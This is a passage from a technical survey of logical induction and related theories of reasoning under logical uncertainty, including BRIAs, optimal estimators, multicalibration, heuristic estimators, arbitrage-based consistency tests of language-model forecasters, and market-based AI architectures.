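That assumption causes trouble when the rewards depend on the agent's choice. In the problem with the 50-cent option, an agent that always takes the 50 cents earns as much as it can, but has a regret of 50 cents a day because the other option always "held" $1. An agent can get low regret there by choosing at random, provided the environment can't predict its random numbers. Oesterheld and colleagues object to requiring low regret, and give an example where it means low earnings. The rewards in their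 example depend on the probability p that the agent takes the first of two options. The first option pays 25 cents plus 50 cents times p, and the second pays the same amount plus another 25 cents times p.

| p | First option pays | Second option pays | Agent's average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 cents | 25 cents | 25 cents | 0 |
| ½ | 50 cents | 62.5 cents | 56.25 cents | 6.25 cents |
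| 1 | 75 cents | $1 | 75 cents | 25 cents |

An agent that minimises regret always takes the second option and earns 25 cents. A BRIA that doesn't randomise earns 75 cents whenever it takes the first option, so it learns to take that one.

This is a version of Newcomb's problem, a philosophical puzzle about an agent whose rewards depend on a prediction of its choice. The BRIA does well because the environment responds correctly to every choice, including tests. If the market can't foresee the test days, the guarantee doesn't carry over to Garrabrant's problem of the $5 and $10 bills with a bonus. A hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $108 would then keep its promise whenever the agent tested it while in the habit of taking the $5, so the agent would have to give up that habit.

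### Comparison with logical induction

Both theories test a large class of efficient programs, give influence to those that do well, and let programs specialise. For example, a trader might trade only in digits of π, and a hypothesis might make promises only about one kind of decision that comes up every 10,000 days.

The main difference is that a decision-maker has to act on advice to test it, while a logical inductor can test an unproven trader by giving it a tiny amount of money, which barely moves the prices. Oesterheld's example on AXRP is a friend who tells you to exercise more. You can check the friend's predictions without acting on them, but if you ignore the advice, you never learn whether it was good.

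A BRIA therefore never stops making occasional bad choices. If it had to price a share in a fair coin toss each day, it would settle on one answer on almost all days but still give every other available answer infinitely often. A logical inductor's prices for unpredictable sentences, by contrast, converge to the right frequency. The BRIA criterion also doesn't require related estimates to be coherent, and Oesterheld and colleagues ask whether a stronger version could require this. They conjecture that one could build a BRIA from a logical inductor whose actions include some pseudorandom exploration.

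### Only the long run, and only one decision at a time

Like the logical induction criterion, the BRIA criterion allows any behaviour for the first million days. How soon an agent improves depends on when the right hypothesis gets enough money for a test and how many bad ones the agent tests in the meantime. Larger allowances let the right hypothesis be tested sooner, but they also lead the agent to test more bad ones.

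A BRIA also treats each day's decision separately. If taking a blue box gives a high reward today but lowers the rewards for the next 1,000 days, it learns to take the blue box. If the task divides into episodes, an agent can avoid this by choosing a plan for a whole episode as a single option. For tasks that never restart, Oesterheld suggested on AXRP that hypotheses could bid on the total of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less, and that the winner could receive its payment gradually. He had not worked this out in detail. One problem is that a hypothesis with a good 100-day plan may not win every auction, and a single test of a bad hypothesis on day 50 could spoil the plan. The first hypothesis would have to promise less to allow for this, so its plan might never start.

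Garrabrant's second obstacle concerns decisions that affect each other through a prediction. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss and then takes either $5 or $10. After heads, it also receives $100 times the probability, according to a predictor who can't see the coin, that it would have taken the $5 after tails. If the predictor predicts the agent's choices perfectly, an agent that always takes the $10 averages $10. An agent that takes the $5 after tails and the $10 after heads gets $5 after tails and $110 after heads, for an average of $57.50. But once the coin has landed tails, the agent earns $5 more by taking the $10.

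An ordinary Bayesian could choose a policy for both outcomes using its beliefs from before the toss. Garrabrant says nobody knows how to do this with a logical inductor, which has no fixed starting beliefs to go back to. The BRIA theorems don't help either, because the only guaranteed amount in each decision is the $10.

The 2023 paper still seems to be the fullest account of BRIAs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, proposes another way to base choices on market beliefs. A program could use a logical inductor's prices to judge how likely another program is to cooperate when it can't yet prove whether the other will. The other program's move settles that bet every time. But a program trying to predict how the other would respond to a move it never makes has the same problem as the agent that never takes the $10.

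## Could the same guarantees be had without a market?

A trader that buys S shares of a sentence at price P gains S × (t − P), where t is 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. The logical induction criterion limits the running total of these gains. Two other theories limit the same product but average it over a collection of questions, so they need no trading. Further proposals change what a hypothesis has to predict, or how a reasoner responds to proofs and arguments.

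### Accuracy over a distribution of questions

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy 2016) gives the example of a car with the licence plate 7614829. A friend offers a bet that pays $10 if the number is prime and loses $1 if it is composite. By the rule in Yuan's example, a number of that size has about a 6.3% chance of being prime. This one is odd and isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 2, 3/2 and 5/4, to about 24% (Kosoy rounds earlier and gets 22%). At that chance the bet is worth taking, even though it loses because the number is composite (271 × 28,099).

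One answer can't show whether 24% was a good estimate, so Kosoy scores a method by its average error over many questions. For each size k, there is a probability distribution over questions, such as whether a random k-digit number is prime. A polynomial-time estimator P is optimal if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P(x) − f(x))<sup>2</sup> ≤ average of (Q(x) − f(x))<sup>2</sup> + ε(k).

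Here x is a question of size k, f(x) is its correct answer (1 for yes and 0 for no), and ε(k) is an allowance that shrinks towards zero as k grows.

A closely related condition requires the average of S(x) × (f(x) − P(x)) to be close to zero for every efficient program S. This average is a trader's mean gain from buying S(x) shares at price P(x). If it were well above zero, moving each estimate slightly in the direction of S(x) would reduce the error. Calibration in a given range, such as 70% to 80%, follows if enough of the estimates lie in that range, because S can buy one share whenever P(x) does. Kosoy also proves that optimal estimates for two incompatible properties add up to an optimal estimate for "one or the other".

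This theory provides stronger guarantees than logical induction in two respects. Any two optimal estimators for the same problem nearly agree on average, whereas two logical inductors can disagree by about 50 cents every day. The theory also covers some questions with false premises, for which logical inductors have no guarantee. If a false premise is hard enough for efficient programs to detect, all optimal estimators nearly agree on what would follow from it.

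Kosoy constructs an optimal estimator for problems where an efficient program can produce random questions together with roughly correct answers. For example, it may be easy to scramble a secret number but hard to unscramble it. A program that picks the secret first and then scrambles it can produce any number of questions about the secret, along with the answers. The estimator generates a batch of these questions, runs every short program on them, and uses the program with the lowest squared error.

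This estimator runs in polynomial time, even though it has to compete with every polynomial-time program. The best possible error lies between 0 and 1, so it can fall by 0.01 at most 100 times as the time limit rises. Allowing polynomially more time therefore barely helps for most time limits, and Kosoy chooses an allowance ε loose enough to cover the exceptions.

But some problems have no optimal estimator, including some that logical induction handles well. Suppose there is only one question of each size, such as whether a certain remote digit of π is even. One efficient program always outputs yes and another always outputs no, so at each size one of them has zero error. An optimal estimator must do nearly as well as whichever is right, so its error must go to zero. If no efficient program can predict the digits, that is impossible. A logical inductor would price these sentences at about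 50 cents.

### A fixed class of tests

Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, also average over a distribution, but they fix the tests in advance. They consider a predictor that gives each patient a probability of surviving for five years. Someone could use these probabilities to invent outcomes, for example by letting a patient with a 70% prediction "survive" with a 70% chance. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable if, for every test A in the chosen class,

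|Pr(A accepts a real outcome) − Pr(A accepts an invented one)| ≤ ε.

The real outcomes may be completely determined. If half the patients are certain to survive but no test in the class can tell which half, a prediction of 50% for everyone passes.

If the tests take each patient's prediction as an input, the requirement is essentially equivalent to multicalibration. Multicalibration means that in every group from a fixed collection, about 70% of the members with a 70% prediction survive, and likewise for other predictions. A test for a group resembles a trader that specialises in one kind of sentence.

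The usual way to build such a predictor is to find a test that it fails, correct it, and repeat. Suppose the predictor starts at 50% for every patient, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A test then shows that its predictions are at least 10 percentage points too low on average for a group containing at least a fifth of the patients. Raising the group's predictions by that gap lowers the overall error by at least 0.2 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.002. The error can't fall below zero, so the predictor needs at most 125 corrections of this kind. The limits on traders' profits in the published logical induction algorithm are far looser.

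In practice, the procedure has to estimate these gaps from samples. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) gives a version with small corrections that keeps the error below ε with any chosen probability below 1. For the algorithm in *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023), the number of samples per correction depends on ε and on how varied the class of tests is, but not on how complicated the world is.

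The finished predictor is also fairly small. If each test is a circuit with s components, Dwork and colleagues can build the predictor from s/ε<sup>2</sup> components, up to a constant factor. This bound rises sharply if a test can query the predictor about other patients. With q such queries, it becomes s × q<sup>O(1/ε²)</sup>, and 1/ε<sup>2</sup> is already 100 when ε is 10%. They also show that, under plausible assumptions, polynomial size isn't always possible with such tests. Logical inductors have a similar problem, since traders that could compute an inductor's prices would exploit it.

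These guarantees hold only if future questions come from the same distribution as the samples. They also don't make answers to related questions coherent unless a test checks the relation. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) lists efficient and meaningful calibration for questions with more than two possible answers as an open problem.

### Hypotheses about part of the world

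A multicalibrated predictor can be right about one group without a complete theory of everyone else. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) proves a similar result for a single infinite sequence of observations. Suppose the bits come in pairs, and the second bit of each pair always copies the first. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis must also give probabilities for the first bits, but the first bits may follow a rule too complicated for any hypothesis on the Bayesian's list.

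An incomplete model is a set of probability distributions that contains every weighted average of its members. The copying model contains every distribution in which the second bit copies the first, whatever the first bit's probabilities are. Another model might contain every distribution in which a sensor gives each of its three possible readings with probability at least 10%. This condition holds for any sensor that has a 30% chance of giving a uniformly random reading.

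Kosoy adapts the market from logical induction, using gamblers in place of traders. A gambler for the copying model bets that every second bit will be a copy, and always wins. As in logical induction, no gambler's profit can grow without limit, so the forecast can give a copy a chance of 70% or less only finitely many times.

The main theorem covers any list of incomplete models that meets some technical conditions. If the true process belongs to one of them, the forecasts approach that model with probability 1. The parts of the world that the model doesn't describe may behave in any way, and may even react to the forecasts. As with logical induction, the theorem gives no rate of convergence, and Kosoy doesn't address how much computation the forecasts need.

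Learning a partial pattern is sometimes possible without a market. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) studies a version of Solomonoff's predictor that can consult an idealised device about how programs behave, including programs that use the device themselves. It proves that this predictor learns incomplete models that put upper and lower limits on probabilities, and it bounds the predictor's expected total squared error. It also cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that dominating every computable source, as Solomonoff's original predictor does, isn't enough to learn patterns that hold only at selected positions. The new predictor succeeds because of the device, which no program can fully implement.

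### A Bayesian that no order of proofs can mislead

A logical inductor's prices converge no matter what order the deductive process releases theorems in. A Bayesian that conditions on theorems doesn't have this guarantee. *All Mathematicians are Trollable* proves that if a program can compute the Bayesian's probabilities, someone can push its belief in many sentences up and down forever by choosing which theorems to show it.

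For example, suppose the Bayesian gives A a probability of 50%. B is a theorem, but the Bayesian doesn't know this and gives it a probability of 50% whether or not A is true. Since B is a theorem, so is "A implies B". Learning that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which lowers the probability of A to one third. Ten such theorems lower it below 0.1%. Theorems of the form "not-A implies C" have the opposite effect, and twenty of them then raise it above 99.9%. There are always more suitable theorems, because if the Bayesian gave every theorem a probability well above 50% given A, it would give every refutable sentence a probability well below 50%. It would then separate theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

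This matters even if nobody is trying to mislead the Bayesian, because the "troll" in *You can't beat a troll by predicting it* stands for a bad order of proofs in the reasoner's own theorem prover.

In *An Untrollable Mathematician*, Abram Demski presents a solution by Sam Eisenstat. It starts with a random list of sentences:

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
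2. Draw a sentence at random according to the weights. If it contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", discard it and draw again.
3. Add the sentence to the list and repeat forever.

A sentence's probability is the chance that it appears somewhere on the list. Demski had used a similar list before, but Eisenstat's idea was to treat the list's order as the order in which proofs arrive. When the prover announces "A implies B", the reasoner conditions on this being the next sentence on the list, not just on its being true.

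The rest of the list is then a fresh series of draws that must be consistent with everything announced so far. The reasoner's beliefs therefore depend on which sentences the prover has announced but not on their order. Until the announcements settle A, the next draw could be A, so the probability of A can't fall below A's weight. If A and not-A each have a weight of 1%, the probability of A stays between 1% and 99%, whereas the ordinary Bayesian's probability for A could fall below one in a million after twenty theorems.

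Demski also shows that all the probabilities converge, and that they become fully coherent if the prover eventually outputs every logical truth. A program can compute the probabilities to any desired accuracy.

A commenter on *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* objected that the protection is weak for most sentences. The weights add up to 1, so at most 100 sentences can have a weight of 1% or more, and all the others could still swing outside the range from 1% to 99% before settling. The prior also doesn't learn from patterns, which is a more serious weakness. A thousand announced digits of π don't change its probabilities for the next digit unless some announced sentence connects them, whereas a logical inductor would learn the digits' frequencies.

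### Arguments instead of track records

A type of argument gains influence over a logical inductor's beliefs after traders who use it have made money. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, propose a "heuristic estimator" that would respond to the argument itself. It would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it, and return a best guess of the quantity's value. It would start by treating quantities as independent and revise the guess when an argument showed how they were related.

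For example, we can estimate how common pairs of primes x and x + 2 are near 10<sup>100</sup>. By Yuan's figure, about one number in 230 is prime, so about one x in 53,000 would start a pair if x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other. But if x is prime then it is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles the estimate. Similar arguments about divisibility by 3 and 5 multiply it by 3/4 and 15/16. With all the larger primes included, the total correction is a factor of about 1.32, which gives one x in 40,000.

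For pairs x and x + 1, the first estimate would also be one in 53,000, but the correct answer is zero because one of the two numbers is always even. A single argument can overturn a heuristic estimate, and nothing in the estimate indicates that such an argument exists.

Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a good estimator should have, such as respecting proofs and giving the same estimate when arguments are repeated or rearranged. They knew of no estimator with all six. Treating every step of a calculation as independent is too crude. For example, if x, y and z are random bits, "x or y" and "y or z" are each true three quarters of the time, so assuming independence gives a 3/8 chance that exactly one of them is true. The correct answer is 2/8, because both are true whenever y is 1. They also tried a method that tracks selected correlations, but it often gave probabilities below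 0 or above 1.

Even an ideal estimator could be misled by true arguments chosen selectively. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is zero. If only A is 1, the sum is −1, but a proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) adds the principle that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Its example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, …, √120. With no other information, the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises it to 90.5, and proofs for all twenty digits bring it to the correct value, 78. Before the estimator reads the first proof, its forecast of its next estimate should be 90. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit.

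A program could satisfy this principle just by using a special rule for questions about its own estimates, so the paper also studies errors over a distribution of problems. It requires the average of X × (correct value − estimate) to be zero for each of a few chosen quantities X. This is close to Kosoy's condition, which uses every efficient program instead of a short list. Even with the short list, the paper proves that finding a linear estimator that meets the requirement is #P-hard for one type of problem about products of random variables.

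The Alignment Research Center's more recent *Competing with sampling* compares heuristic estimates with random sampling. In its example, a simple argument gives an average of zero for a function of n bits. A program then checks 100 inputs, and the function equals 1 on all of them. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a heuristic estimator should return 100/2<sup>n</sup>, because no argument connects these inputs with the others. A logical inductor would be closer to the sampler, since traders can profit from a pattern without explaining it.

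The aim is to match the accuracy of sampling in the same amount of time, using an explanation of the function's structure. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says there is no clear definition of the kind of estimate that counts. It also assumes that whenever independence fails, some further argument can explain the failure. In *Returning to ARC*, the center's executive director makes a similar bet, but gives the center only about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete.

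There has been definite progress in one special case, a simple type of neural network with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for estimating such a network's average output. The method tracks averages, variances and some higher-order correlations from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network. For a network with n units per layer and a target error of ε, it takes time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>, compared with n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> for sampling. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, polynomial functions at each unit, and a small enough target error. In experiments with 256 units per layer, the method was sometimes over 100 times better than sampling. Random networks have no learned structure, so these results don't yet test whether explanations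 can correct a failed assumption of independence.

### Which guarantees need a market?

| Method | What it needs | When its guarantees hold | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inductor | a supply of proofs | mostly in the limit | more than any trader it resists |
| Optimal estimator | a distribution of questions, usually with sample answers | on average, for large questions | polynomial, if it can generate sample answers |
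| Multicalibrated predictor | sample answers and a fixed class of tests | after a known number of samples | moderate, unless tests can query the predictor |
| Forecaster with incomplete models | a list of partial hypotheses | in the limit | not analysed |
| Eisenstat's prior | weights for sentences and a supply of proofs | limits on each probability at once, convergence later | computable, but with no bound on time |
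| Heuristic estimator | arguments | only in special cases so far | low in those cases |

Calibration, low bias and sensible probabilities for unpredictable facts are all possible without a market. They follow whenever S × (t − P) has to stay small for a rich enough class of efficient tests, whether the tests are traders, competing programs or groups of patients. Withstanding tests that have access to the predictor takes a lot of computation with or without a market.

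A market can give guarantees that hold from the first round, such as the limit on a Kelly market's extra loss. Logical induction's guarantees have no deadline because it admits infinitely many traders and lets proofs arrive arbitrarily late, not because it uses a market.

The market is most useful when there is no distribution of questions and no supply of sample answers. A trader can bet on a single series of sentences, wait as long as necessary for each proof, and gain influence if it does well. Valuing a trader's shares in plausible worlds also tests it on sentences that nobody will ever settle, which an average over answered questions can't do. Eisenstat's prior is coherent in the limit without trading, but it doesn't learn patterns. Among these methods, only logical induction has been proved both to be coherent in the limit and to learn patterns.

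None of the test-based methods determines how far a new argument should move an estimate when there is no record of how well similar arguments have worked. Heuristic estimators are meant to do this, but nobody has found a general one.

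## Has any of this shaped real AI reasoners?

Garrabrant and colleagues didn't intend logical inductors for practical use. They compare logical inductors with Solomonoff's predictor, which can't be used directly either but led to useful ideas about combining predictors into an ensemble. Logical induction could influence AI in a similar way. Engineers could build systems that contain a market, researchers could use arbitrage to test systems without one, and theorists could use the concept to analyse how AI agents reason. Most of the evidence of such influence so far comes from testing.

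### Arbitrage as a test of forecasts

People increasingly ask language models, the programs behind chatbots, for forecasts. A forecast about 2028 can't be scored until then, but its consistency with other forecasts can be checked immediately. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) does this by measuring how much a trader could be sure to win by betting against a model's forecasts.

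"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" treats a model's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker that uses Hanson's logarithmic rule. A trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The score for a group of related forecasts is the largest profit the trader can guarantee.

Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance and its negation 60%. The trader does best by moving the prices to about 44.9 and 55.1 cents, which earns about 1 cent whatever happens. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but the guaranteed profit is 5.7 cents because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. Paleka and colleagues count a check as failed if the profit is at least 1 cent.

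They used ten checks on two sets of questions that resolved in mid-2024. One set came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and a language model wrote the other from news articles. The forecasters were models of that time, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, and they answered each question separately. The table shows how closely each forecaster's arbitrage score tracked its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes. A positive correlation means more coherent forecasters were also more accurate.

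| Check | Requirement | Correlation, forecasting sites | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | P is no likelier than anything it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And–or | P plus Q equals "P and Q" plus "P or Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | "P and Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.68 | 0.54 |
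| Or | "P or Q" is within the limits set by P and Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q given P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | the same rule for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P equals the weighted average of "P given Q" and "P given not-Q" | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

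Much of the overall correlation between coherence and accuracy may just reflect that better models do better at both. The models' error rates on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional checks correlated with those scores considerably more strongly than the exam did, but they were the best of ten checks, and Paleka and colleagues tested a limited range of forecasters.

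Failures were common. Even o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed 58% of the negation checks and 56% of the paraphrase checks on questions from the forecasting sites.

### Do corrected forecasts become more accurate?

The trader's preferred prices are a coherent set of forecasts, so Paleka and colleagues tried using them to correct a model's forecasts. Their program, ArbitrageForecaster, takes a question, generates related ones, gets a model's probabilities for them all, and returns a corrected probability for the original. It can repeat the process on its corrected forecasts.

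With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the corrections improved coherence on the checks used to make them, and further rounds improved it more. But the corrections didn't reliably improve accuracy or coherence on other checks.

This doesn't conflict with Joyce's argument that for every incoherent set of beliefs, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every world, because that argument is about total error. Moving forecasts of 50% for P and 60% for not-P to 45% and 55% lowers their total squared error by only 0.005, whether or not P happens. But if P happens, the forecast for P has become less accurate. ArbitrageForecaster returns only that forecast, so Joyce's argument doesn't guarantee that its answer will improve.

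A forecaster can also pass several checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks.

### Tests of newer models

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, which can be combined into 14 events, such as "the return is in one of the two middle ranges". The models answered each question in a separate session.

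Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then finds the largest guaranteed profit for a trader who can buy and sell at most one share in total. This tests every coherence requirement on the 14 answers, whereas Paleka and colleagues tested selected relations. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 40% and 38.33%, but their combination 81.67%. A trader can buy a third of a share in each range, sell a third of a share in the combination, and make about 1.1 cents.

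The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Newer and generally stronger models were less coherent on this task than GPT-OSS-120B. Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216, but gave nearly the same ranking of the models (rank correlation 0.91). Of the 105 possible pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence, but only 32 in accuracy.

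Andrews and Sarkar then varied the questions they put to GPT-OSS-120B. Many irrelevant remarks, including "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made its answers less coherent. The largest increases in incoherence, up to about tenfold, came from a remark that the user's gut feeling was 70% and from one expressing optimism. Naming the company or adding a news headline also made the answers less coherent, though both are relevant. Random variation explains little of this, since 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs.

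When the model answered all 14 questions at once, the incoherence almost disappeared. A user who asks one question at a time doesn't get that benefit.

### Training a model against a trader

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using the trader's guaranteed profit as a penalty in training. The penalty needs only questions whose logical relations are known, not their correct answers. A footnote describes the logical induction criterion as a related condition. Andrews stresses that a coherent model can still have terrible beliefs or goals, so the penalty can only supplement other kinds of training.

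Coherence can also improve as a by-product of other training. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to forecast real events reduced its arbitrage violations on the checks of Paleka and colleagues by 15% overall. Violations on the "and" check fell by 75%, but violations on the negation check got worse.

Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, cites logical induction as an inspiration and trains small language models directly against a trader. One of his theorems shows why training on text alone can produce incoherence. Suppose half of all texts come from an author who asserts φ and writes formally 80% of the time, and the other half from an author who denies φ and writes informally 80% of the time. A model that predicts these texts perfectly gives φ a probability of 80% after a formal question and 20% after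 an informal one. A trader can buy a share in φ for 20 cents after the informal question, sell one for 80 cents after the formal question, and keep the 60-cent difference.

Style is evidence about a text's author, so the model isn't making a mistake about the texts. But a user's choice of style is no evidence about φ. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference between the model's answers to two versions of a question, because ordinary training never compares them.

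Dragonevskiy's trader bets against a model when its probabilities for a sentence and its negation don't add up to 100%, or when it answers a question differently in Russian and English. In the first training experiment, the trader's profits on negations almost vanished, but in two of the four runs the model's probabilities stopped reflecting which sentences were true. Some ended up near 50%, while others were extreme and consistent with each other but wrong.

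He then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities on statements whose truth was known. The table shows the trader's guaranteed profit per share traded for a model with 1.5 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers).

| Training | Negation, median | Russian and English, average |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 23.7 cents | 9.7 cents |
| Answering factual questions | 28.2 cents | 11.6 cents |
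| Also the accuracy penalty | 11.8 cents | 13.7 cents |
| Also the trader | 0.15 cents | 4.1 cents |

Training on facts alone made the model less coherent, and only the trader reduced the disagreement between languages. The model trained with all three parts answered 84.8% of new factual questions correctly, about the same as the 83.2% for the model trained on facts alone.

These results come from small models and mostly simple, artificial sentences. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the method again removed the negation errors, but accuracy on factual questions fell to about chance in one run in four. The original model also had almost no incoherence on most of the basic tests. But Dragonevskiy found that it was nearly certain of almost everything, including statements about fictional things, so a low arbitrage score can come from misplaced confidence.

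### Markets that choose actions

Research on AI systems with internal markets began decades before logical induction. Most of it is in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2025) traces this research to John Holland's "bucket brigade" of the 1980s, in which simple rules bid for the right to post messages on a shared board. Jürgen Schmidhuber later let the rules choose their own bids and kept the total credit fixed.

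Eric Baum's 1999 Hayek machine added strict property rights. At each step, many small programs bid for the right to act and collect any reward. The winner pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, and then sells the right to the next winner.

Suppose a locked box contains $1. One program can unlock it and pays 30 cents for the right to act. A second program, which can only take money out of an open box, then pays the first 80 cents for the right to act and takes the $1. The first program gains 50 cents and the second gains 20 cents, although only the second received the reward. If other programs can do the same jobs, competition pushes the bids up towards the full value of each position.

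These payments reward actions whose benefits come only later, which the BRIA auction doesn't do. In 2020, Michael Chang and colleagues changed the auction so that the winner pays the second-highest bid. They proved that this market has an equilibrium where no program gains by changing its bid, and that this equilibrium produces the best possible sequence of actions. The proof doesn't show how quickly a market of learning programs would reach that equilibrium.

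Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh call this design a "deep market", because one thing passes through a long series of owners. They propose a "wide market" in which programs trade separate parts of the world, called goods, and work on them at the same time. A program that turns iron into steel wouldn't need to value anything else. But each step requires prices at which supply matches demand for every good. Computing these prices is often intractable, and they assume that some method for finding them is available.

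For any neural network of a standard type, there is provably a deep market that performs the same calculation. The proof makes each layer a trader and gives money only to the traders with the right weights. This requires knowing the weights in advance, so the theorem shows that a market can represent a trained network but does not show that trading could train one.

They also relate prices to backpropagation, the usual method for working out how each part of a network affects the final error. If a program turns one unit of iron into two units of steel, and steel sells for $3 a unit, an extra unit of iron is worth $6 to the program. Repeating this calculation backwards through a fixed chain of producers gives the price of every good, using the same chain rule as backpropagation.

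The rest of the paper is a proposal. For example, language models could bid for the right to add the next step to a chain of reasoning, and people would reward the final answer. The paper reports no experiments and lists obstacles. Trying out large numbers of simple traders is much less efficient than backpropagation, which calculates how to change each weight. A market must also store many more traders than it uses at any one time. The paper calls for theorems showing that a good strategy would get a fair test, like those about BRIAs and logical inductors.

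### Markets of AI agents

AI agents can already trade in ordinary prediction markets. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) tested whether they could combine what each of them knew. Three language models took turns trading shares in a yes-or-no question for three, six or nine rounds. The answer depended on three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. Together the traders knew all three, and in theory rational traders would always push the price to the correct answer.

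There were four versions. In the easy one, each trader saw one signal, and a share paid out if at least two signals were yes. In the medium and hard ones, it paid out only if all three were yes. The medium version was easier than the hard one because the last trader saw a no and so knew immediately that the share would not pay out.

In the hardest version, a share paid out if exactly two signals were yes, and each trader saw the two signals that belonged to the others. All three signals were in fact yes, so the share was worthless. Rational traders would reason as follows:

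1. The first trader sees two yeses and sets the price at 50 cents, because the unseen signal could be either. If both had been no, the price would be zero, so everyone learns that the second and third signals aren't both no.
2. The second trader also sees two yeses and leaves the price at 50 cents.
3. The third trader sees that the first two signals are yes. If the third were no, the second trader would have seen it, worked out that the second signal was yes, and raised the price to $1. The price didn't move, so the third signal must be yes, and the third trader lowers the price to zero.

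Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, from small open-weight ones to GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. In the typical market, the final price of the correct answer was close to $1 in the two easier versions, 73 cents in the hard version and 50 cents in the hardest, which is no better than chance. Letting the agents post comments, giving them more rounds or telling them to plan ahead made no clear difference. In a further 1,728 markets, telling the agents what had worked in the earlier markets didn't help either.

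In April, Galanis repeated the experiment in 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows how often the final price was within 10 cents of the correct value.

| Version | Four strongest January teams | April teams |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 22.2% | 16.7% |

In the hardest version, the newer models were more cautious but weren't right more often. In their markets, the price ended near 50 cents 66% of the time and was within 10 cents of the wrong answer 10.4% of the time, compared with 30.3% for all the January teams. A price near 50 cents isn't necessarily a reasoning error, because the third trader's inference works only if the other two reasoned correctly. AI companies have released stronger models since April, so these results may be out of date.

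The experiment also leaves out the movement of money to better traders, which is what makes a logical inductor learn. Each trader started every market with £1,000, so earlier results did not affect a trader's influence. Galanis tested whether agents can draw conclusions from prices, but not whether this movement of money improves a market.

### Programs that reason about each other

Theorists have used logical induction to think about agents that can read each other's code. Levine discusses FairBot, a program that cooperates in a Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate with each other. To see why, let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, both programs find the proof they need and cooperate, so φ is true. This conditional is provable in arithmetic, so by Löb's theorem φ is too.

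FairBot needs a complete proof. Levine suggests relying on a logical inductor's prices until there is one. This describes the problem reasonably well, but it helps little in a single encounter, because the inductor's guarantees apply only to long series of similar sentences. The open problem Levine offers mathematicians at this point is about the length of FairBot's proofs, not markets.

Other work on agents that predict each other doesn't use markets. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) builds on Solomonoff's predictor and the idealised device for answering questions about programs. It aims to ensure that an agent's hypotheses include the true behaviour of its environment, even when the environment contains other agents like itself.

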